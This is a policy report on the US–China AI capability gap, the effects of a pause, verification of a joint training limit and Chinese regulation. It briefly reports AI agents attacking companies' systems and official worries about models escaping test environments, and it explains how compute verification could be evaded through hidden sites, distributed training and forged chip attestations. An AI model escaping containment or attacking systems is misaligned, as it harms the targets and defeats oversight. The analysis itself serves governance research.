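Public estimates compare released models because nobody outside the companies can compare the unreleased ones. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

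This compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, but the two comparisons largely coincide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, so including closed Chinese models would not have narrowed the gap that month. Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so a one-month difference in the gap means little.

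Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

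In newer figures, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months in October, even with the stronger GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap widened again.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | Open-weight and closed models | 6–7 months |
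| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | Open-weight and closed models | About 7 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and closed models | 4–7 months |

The true gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would make the gap nearly eight months. American companies also use models internally before they release them, and Chinese companies may do the same.

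A gap in months also doesn't show how much better the leader's newest model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the usual method finds the date when a closed model first reached the follower's score. By that method GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, was only 3.4 months behind, even though Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index.

### A six-month pause and a four-month gap

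Suppose American developers are four months ahead and all of them stop improving their models for six months. Chinese developers continue at the normal American speed. If they advance independently, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead when the pause ends. Both countries then work at the same speed, so the United States stays two months behind.

Suppose Chinese developers learn from American models and need four months to reproduce a new model's capabilities. They still catch up four months into the pause, because the models they are reproducing already exist, but then they have no more models to copy. If they can make no progress alone, they are still level with American developers when the pause ends, and the American lead returns to four months soon afterwards.

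In a middle case, they can make progress alone at half speed. They are then one month ahead when the pause ends, and the Americans overtake them two months later.

| Time since the pause began | China advances independently | China learns, and works alone at half speed | China depends entirely on American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | US 4 months ahead | US 4 months ahead | US 4 months ahead |
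| 4 months | Level | Level | Level |
| 6 months (pause ends) | China 2 months ahead | China 1 month ahead | Level |
| 10 months | China 2 months ahead | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead |
| 16 months | China 2 months ahead | US 4 months ahead | US 4 months ahead |

A pause therefore causes the United States to lose its lead in every column, but the loss is permanent only in the first. With a larger initial lead of eight months, the United States would still be two months ahead after the pause, even if China advanced independently.

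There is some evidence that Chinese developers learn from American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Anthropic has made a similar accusation against MiniMax. The White House and Anthropic both have an interest in tighter controls on China.

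Epoch's compute estimates are less partisan but less direct. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 148. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many, and scored 150. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, that improvement would explain a factor of only about 1.7. Copying could explain some of the rest, but so could better Chinese engineering or an error in the GPT-5 figure, which Epoch labels speculative.

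Chinese companies also publish their own methods, so they don't depend entirely on American models. The middle column is probably closest to the truth, though half speed is only an illustration.

These calculations assume that research stops completely. A partial slowdown would erode the lead more slowly. If American research ran at 90 percent of its normal speed, China would need 40 months to close a four-month gap. Rules on disclosure or laboratory security need not slow research even that much, so a country could adopt them alone and lose little of its lead.

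A pause by one company is different, because other American companies would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did.

### Whether a larger lead makes a slowdown easier

Anthropic argues in its outlook for 2028 that a larger American lead would give more time for safety. The arithmetic supports this, since a country 12 months ahead could stop for six months and still be six months ahead.

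Others think that trying to win the race makes cooperation less likely. When one country cuts off another's chip supply, the other has more reason to make its own chips and to see a proposed slowdown as a trick, as Chinese state media did in September. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two leaders still promised to cooperate more on AI.

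*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a model in which both views can be right. Two teams race to build a powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of safety, s, is the chance that it avoids a disaster. The lead, d, is measured as a fraction of the progress a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Hostility, e, is 0 if a team is just as happy for its rival to win safely, and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

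The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting its rival to overtake it. To overtake, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth s(1 − e) to it. It therefore overtakes if s − d is greater than s(1 − e). The safest level the leader can choose without losing is

s = d / e

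up to a maximum of 1.

If dropping every precaution would gain a team 12 months and the leader is four months ahead, d is one third. At maximum hostility, the leader can maintain a safety level of only one third. At a hostility of 0.5, it can maintain two thirds. If chip controls then extend the lead to six months but raise hostility from 0.5 to 0.75, the safety level stays at two thirds because the added hostility cancels the benefit of the longer lead.

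Real governments don't know each other's position this precisely, and nobody can measure hostility on such a scale. But the model shows that the two sides disagree about whether chip controls increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase hostility.

It also assumes that the leader will give up some of its lead to work on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the American side of the AI talks, called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that wants a lead for that reason may never agree to give any of it up.

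### How a joint limit could be verified

If both countries slowed down equally, neither would fall behind, but each would want proof that the other was complying. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

Verification would probably start with each country declaring its large data centres, the chips in them and any training runs above the limit. Each country would check the other's list against satellite images, sales records and its own intelligence. China and the United States do not exchange such lists now, although MIRI's draft treaty would require them to.

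Inspectors could then count chips at the declared sites, though they would not have to check every one. If 1 percent of the chips on a list were missing, a random sample of 300 serial numbers would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. The New START arms control treaty, which expired in February 2026, is a precedent for such visits. It allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year.

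Electricity use can show whether a site is larger or busier than its owner declared, but it is less reliable for showing what the chips are doing. A large training run tends to use power steadily for weeks, while demand from customers rises and falls during the day. An owner could hide this difference by running useless calculations. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the run producing answers, as it does for customers.

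To check a particular training run, inspectors would need evidence from the chips themselves. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat short sections of it to check that the resulting weights matched the fingerprints. The method is still being researched. Different chips can produce slightly different numbers from the same calculation, and neither country would want the other's inspectors to copy its weights.

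Tamper-resistant hardware could automatically report a chip's activity or prevent its use in an unauthorised run. Some of this technology exists: Nvidia's H100 can produce a signed statement about the software it is running, and Nvidia has developed optional software for estimating a chip's location. But these features protect customers or catch smugglers, and a government that owns the chips could spend years attacking them in a laboratory. In 2025 academic researchers forged signed statements of this kind with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

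Distrust is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept American hardware locks in Chinese data centres. The two countries would have to design and inspect the hardware together, then replace or refit millions of chips.

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Used in arms control | A country can leave a site off the list |
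| Chip counts | Possible now at known sites | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellites and power data | In use for large sites | Small sites; little evidence of what chips are doing |
| On-site inspections | Used in arms control, but not for AI | Need consent; risk to trade secrets |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research | Chips must keep trustworthy records |
| Tamper-resistant chips | Some features on sale; full system is research | Physical attacks; older chips |

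A hidden site could still escape these controls. If governments lost track of 1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch counted, about 200,000 would be missing. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days. They would need around 200 megawatts of power. Satellites would probably notice a single site that large but might miss 20 sites of 10 megawatts each.

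The 20 sites would have to train one model together, which is becoming easier. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates at every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In its original tests, it cut communication by a factor of about 500. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would be 2 terabytes. Each site would take about 27 minutes to send it at 10 gigabits a second, and an inspector watching the network could easily mistake the transfer for a backup.

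Nobody has publicly shown that distributed training works at the frontier. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers across three continents. By the usual formula, this took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The method has had two years to improve since then, so treaty drafters should not assume that distributed training will stay small.

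Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches violations before they matter. One hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations within days, but would need more than a year to reach 10^26. A high limit is therefore much easier to verify than a low one, though it also permits more dangerous training.

These methods would miss small experiments. They would also do little to check the waiting period that Amodei proposes, because a company might run its new model on the same chips whether or not it was using the model for AI research. Embedded evaluators could check this, but the United States and China would have to accept each other's inspectors or agree on neutral ones.

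### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden administration officials had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

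Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. It is therefore unclear whether the July attacks by OpenAI's agents would have qualified.

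On 10 November, Bessent set out more ambitious aims, saying he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help two governments agree on when a model is too dangerous to develop further, but exchanging test methods does not require either country to stop developing a model that fails.

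Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations.

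On 20 November Trump announced "joint guardrails", again without details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what they would contain, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The Chinese account is milder. It includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Shortly after the meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not published its own account. There is no joint text, so "minimum guardrails" is only Trump's description of a conversation.

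The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. This goes further than the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI but leave both countries free to train more capable systems.

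The published accounts of these meetings report no commitment by either government to slow frontier research. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

Trump and Xi have another chance to define the guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump expects Xi to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

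## Whether China would go further than other large countries

China has the strictest rules on releasing AI to the public, but not on training it.

| Stage | China | United States | European Union | South Korea | Is China stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | Binding: ethics review of sensitive projects. Draft: a version for AI | Voluntary: White House accord | Binding: notification and safety duties above 10^25 operations, for models meant for the EU market | Binding: risk management above 10^26 operations, with other conditions | On ethics approval, yes; on large training runs, no |
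| Internal use | Voluntary: guidance on agents | Voluntary federally; binding risk summaries in California | Binding, but lawyers dispute the scope | None that clearly applies | No |
| Release | Binding: security assessment and registration before launch | Voluntary testing federally; binding disclosure in California | Binding: safety duties, but no approval before launch | Binding: same duties as for training | Yes |
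| Transfer abroad | Binding: registration. Draft: licences and bans | Binding for chips; none for model weights | None in the AI Act | None in the AI Basic Act | On models, yes; on chips, no |
| Use | Binding: content, labelling and algorithm rules | Binding in some states and industries | Binding: bans on some uses; high-risk duties postponed | Binding: duties in ten areas | On content, yes |

A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission if it means to sell the model in Europe. If it means to sell only in China, no rule makes it report the size of the run, though a committee may have to review the project's ethics. China is stricter at launch. The company would have to register its chatbot before launching it there, but it could start selling in Europe without waiting for approval.

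South Korea's rules depend mostly on what people use AI for. OhmyNews lists areas such as nuclear power, healthcare, hiring and lending. It also reports that the science ministry has received only about a dozen requests to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact.

Chinese officials could regulate training at home using the 10^26 threshold in the Commerce Ministry's draft export controls. ChinaTalk points out that this threshold matches the one in Biden's revoked executive order and California's SB 53, and that the ministry says it consulted international practice. Adapting it for domestic use would take little drafting, but the ministry has proposed it only for exports.

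The United States imposes some of the tightest limits on Chinese research. According to Reuters, Bessent says that the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy with a licence, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while China tries to build its own chips. If the low orders are deliberate policy, the Chinese government already accepts somewhat slower research, though to gain independence from American suppliers rather than for safety.

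### Why China might restrict research more

The Chinese government faces few legal obstacles to sudden action. Party leaders can give an order that ministries and provinces carry out at once. Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws, and companies rarely sue the central government. In 2021 regulators began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed shares in the United States, as the Carnegie Endowment recounts. They stopped Didi from registering new users in China for about 18 months.

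The American government can also stop a company quickly, but it can't keep the company stopped for as long as the Chinese government can. Lutnick moved quickly against Anthropic in June 2026, but he withdrew his order after 18 days, a week after another company had sued.

People who expect China to restrict AI research often cite its earlier crackdowns.

| Target | What the government stopped | How fast | Whether it held |
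|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing, from 2018 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Halted He Jiankui's work within days; created a specific crime in March 2021 | Apparently; no later births are publicly known |
| Cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | All mining | Provinces closed most large mines within about two months | Partly; China had about a fifth of Bitcoin mining again by early 2022 |
| Private tutoring, 2021 | For-profit teaching of school subjects up to about age 15 | The education ministry counted 96% fewer centres 15 months later | Mostly, though private tutors kept teaching in secret |
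| Minors' gaming, 2021 | Online games for under-18s beyond about three hours in a normal week | Took effect two days after the announcement | Partly; children could borrow adults' accounts |

Only the gene-editing case concerned scientific research, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. Chinese rules from 2003 already prohibited implanting edited embryos but set no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. After the international scandal, China made implanting such embryos a crime in 2021 but left most of the research legal. Scientists there may still edit embryos in a laboratory and study them for up to 14 days, whereas Germany makes it a crime to create any embryo for research.

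Cryptocurrency mining is physically more like AI training, because both need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and other regions had profited from the miners but shut them down on orders from the central government, and the Bitcoin network's worldwide computing power fell by about half. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of mining dropped to zero in July 2021 and recovered within months. Their method relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so some miners probably never stopped.

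China could probably enforce an order to stop a frontier training run more effectively than it enforced its ban on cryptocurrency mining, because a frontier training run is much harder to hide. A small mining operation can conceal its electricity use within a factory's.

The tutoring ban was very expensive. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people. But the government became friendlier to the industry as the economy weakened, and in August 2024 the State Council included education and training among the services it wanted people to spend more on.

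David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that an earlier version of the gaming limit, from 2019, had reduced heavy gaming. Regulators have since backed away from another restriction. In December 2023 they proposed curbs on spending in games, and Tencent and its rival NetEase lost about $80 billion in market value in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website the next month.

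China's crackdowns on private tutoring, cryptocurrency mining and gaming by minors are strong evidence that its government can stop an activity quickly. They are weaker evidence that it would stop frontier AI research, because it is relying on AI to catch up with the United States and was not relying on any of those activities to do so.

### Why AI may get gentler treatment

China's leaders thought tutoring made raising children too expensive and cryptocurrency mining wasted electricity, but they want much more AI. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line* (2026).

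On 9 October 2026 China's Communist Party and cabinet issued guidelines calling for breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power. The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that the guidelines also call for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. They caution officials against "swarm-like" rushes into new industries and threaten to hold them responsible for major losses. This could slow data-centre construction, but the aim is to avoid wasting money.

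The 2023 rules on generative AI are a better test than the earlier crackdowns because the government was trying to control AI itself. The April draft required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, a standard the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible to meet. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. Three months later, the final version asked developers only to take effective measures to improve those qualities in their data. It also exempted research that never reaches the public.

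The economy helps to explain the retreat. In 2021, the year of the crackdowns, the economy grew by 8.4 percent. By June 2023, youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent and the release of ChatGPT had made it clear that Chinese developers were behind. The planning ministry was the second of seven bodies to sign the final rules, and the Carnegie Endowment treats this as a sign of the ministry's growing influence. Zhang Linghan, whose group later wrote one of the unofficial drafts of an AI law, used the Party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" as the title of her analysis.

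However, the rules that survived did not ruin the industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says testing requirements delayed some launches and drove some companies away from generative AI, Mint reports. Yet Chinese institutions still produced 35 notable models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States, by Stanford University's count. Because the rules left research largely free, this success is not evidence that the industry would cope with a limit on training, though Chinese officials could still conclude from it that they can be strict without ruining the industry.

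Local governments are another obstacle. Provinces and cities have competed for AI companies since 2017 with research parks and subsidies. The north-eastern province of Liaoning wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. An official with a target like that has little reason to look for an unreported training run. The closure of the mines suggests that Beijing can overrule such officials when it puts pressure on them, but the return of mining suggests that it has to keep up that pressure.

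Chinese developers may also have less to restrict. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks Americans were debating. He said developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too. While Chinese models trail American ones, the American government will probably face each dangerous new capability first, and Beijing will have some months to see what happens.

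### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks about the future of AI in surveys of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

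| By | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2034 | 75% |

The median superforecaster also gave a 50 percent chance of a restriction by 2030. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to the Commission's powers under Article 93, which were about to take effect. Those who expected a later one thought companies would voluntarily hold back dangerous models, so governments would not need to act.

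Two days after the survey closed, Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His order did not count as a restriction before release, because Anthropic had already released both models. It still makes such a restriction look more plausible than when the forecasters answered, although Trump has since promised not to stifle the industry.

The question left out China, where the answer might already have been yes in 2023 if "safety grounds" included political content. The internet regulator's unfinished rules delayed chatbot launches that year. A forecast about China would therefore need a different question, such as whether the government will stop a training run because it considers the model dangerous.

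The forecasts are also about release rather than research. The chance that one of these governments restricts research is presumably lower, because their laws and officials give them more ways to stop a product than an experiment. This is an inference that the panel's answers neither support nor contradict.

The median expert in LEAP also gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happens, experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 percent by 2031, compared with a 50 percent chance of a restricted release by 2030. Multiplying medians is crude, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many forecasters expect governments to act before a disaster on that scale.

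### An accident in China

We can only infer how governments would respond to an accident from similar cases. A train crash is a better guide to China's response than the tutoring ban, because the government prized high-speed rail. On 23 July 2011 two trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Within three weeks the government had cut the top speed from 350 to 300 kilometres an hour, ordered inspections and suspended approval of new lines. It later resumed approvals and built the world's largest network, but trains did not run at 350 again until 2017.

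Chinese AI companies have many opportunities for an accident. The country has nearly 1,000 large language models and its AI industry is investing heavily in agents, according to the Korea Times. In a DeepSeek paper, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors warn that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, Wang Lihong of China's internet regulator called on 1 September 2026 for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The government's May guidance tells developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

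If a Chinese company's agents shut down a bank or a group of hospitals, the government would probably stop the company's services within days, inspect its competitors and punish some managers. It might also halt the training of similar models for weeks or months while officials wrote rules for testing them. That would go further than the United States did after OpenAI's agents attacked other companies in July. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to pause then. The European Commission would first have to evaluate the model and might not be able to stop the training.

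A permanent cap is much less likely. After the Wenzhou train crash, the government wanted safe trains and never considered doing without them. It would probably treat AI the same way, unless the AI accident convinced its leaders that nobody could control more capable models.

China's response would also depend heavily on whether the public found out. In Wenzhou, workers buried part of a wrecked train, and people posted their anger online before censors could contain it. A software failure is easier to conceal. Officials could still punish the company in secret, but they would feel less pressure to restrict everyone else, and foreign governments might never learn of the failure.

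### An accident in another country

China has paused a favoured technology because of a foreign accident before. On 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan, the State Council suspended approval of new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks of existing ones. Approvals resumed in October 2012. China responded faster than most countries but less strictly than Germany, which decided to close all its reactors. American regulators approved new reactors in February 2012.

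The July 2026 attacks did not produce a similar pause in Chinese AI. Chinese officials responded with warnings, new guidance and work on a safety standard for agents, and they dismissed American calls for a slowdown. Reuters reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to analyse the attack on its systems because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. An American accident had given Beijing a way to promote Chinese open-weight models.

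Nobody was hurt in those attacks, so they are a weak guide to how Beijing would respond to a disaster. If an American model killed people or damaged Chinese banks, the response would probably depend on what officials believed had caused it. After Fukushima they could not dismiss the danger as Japanese carelessness, because China was building many reactors of its own. With an AI accident, there would be more room to argue about whether the same thing could happen in China. If officials blamed poor security at one American company, they would probably strengthen China's defences and let Chinese developers continue. If they thought any model of similar ability could do the same, they would have a reason to stop Chinese developers from training models that capable.

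In either case, China is unlikely to restrict research more than the country where the accident happened. If it happened in the United States, the victims, the lawsuits and the company would all be there. If a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad, however, Washington might respond mainly by tightening its limits on chip exports to China, which it already uses to slow Chinese research.

### A verified agreement

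If both countries accepted the same limit on training, their formal commitments would be equally strict. They might still differ in how readily they accepted the limit and how well they complied with it.

Trump currently sounds less willing than Xi to join a worldwide cap on AI research. He told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi has called for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation", but he was asking for wider access to AI, and he has proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. More open-weight models would make a worldwide cap harder to enforce, so his call for cooperation should not count as support for restricting research.

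If Xi agreed to a limit, he could put it into effect more easily than an American president could. China's legislature would almost certainly approve it. An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, or could use an executive agreement instead, which the next president could abandon.

China's record on CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, suggests what might happen after China agreed to a restriction. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to stop producing the gas by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and the next year a team using measurements from South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Factories there had apparently been making the gas illegally. Chinese authorities cracked down, and worldwide emissions soon returned to about their earlier level.

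If the CFC-11 case is a guide, the Chinese government would probably enforce a training limit firmly once foreigners had caught a violation, but it might not look hard for one at a company that a province wanted to keep. Neighbouring countries could detect CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air, but they could not detect a training run that way, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres. In the United States, companies could delay inspections for months by challenging them in court, but journalists and whistleblowers would make a violation harder to hide than in China.
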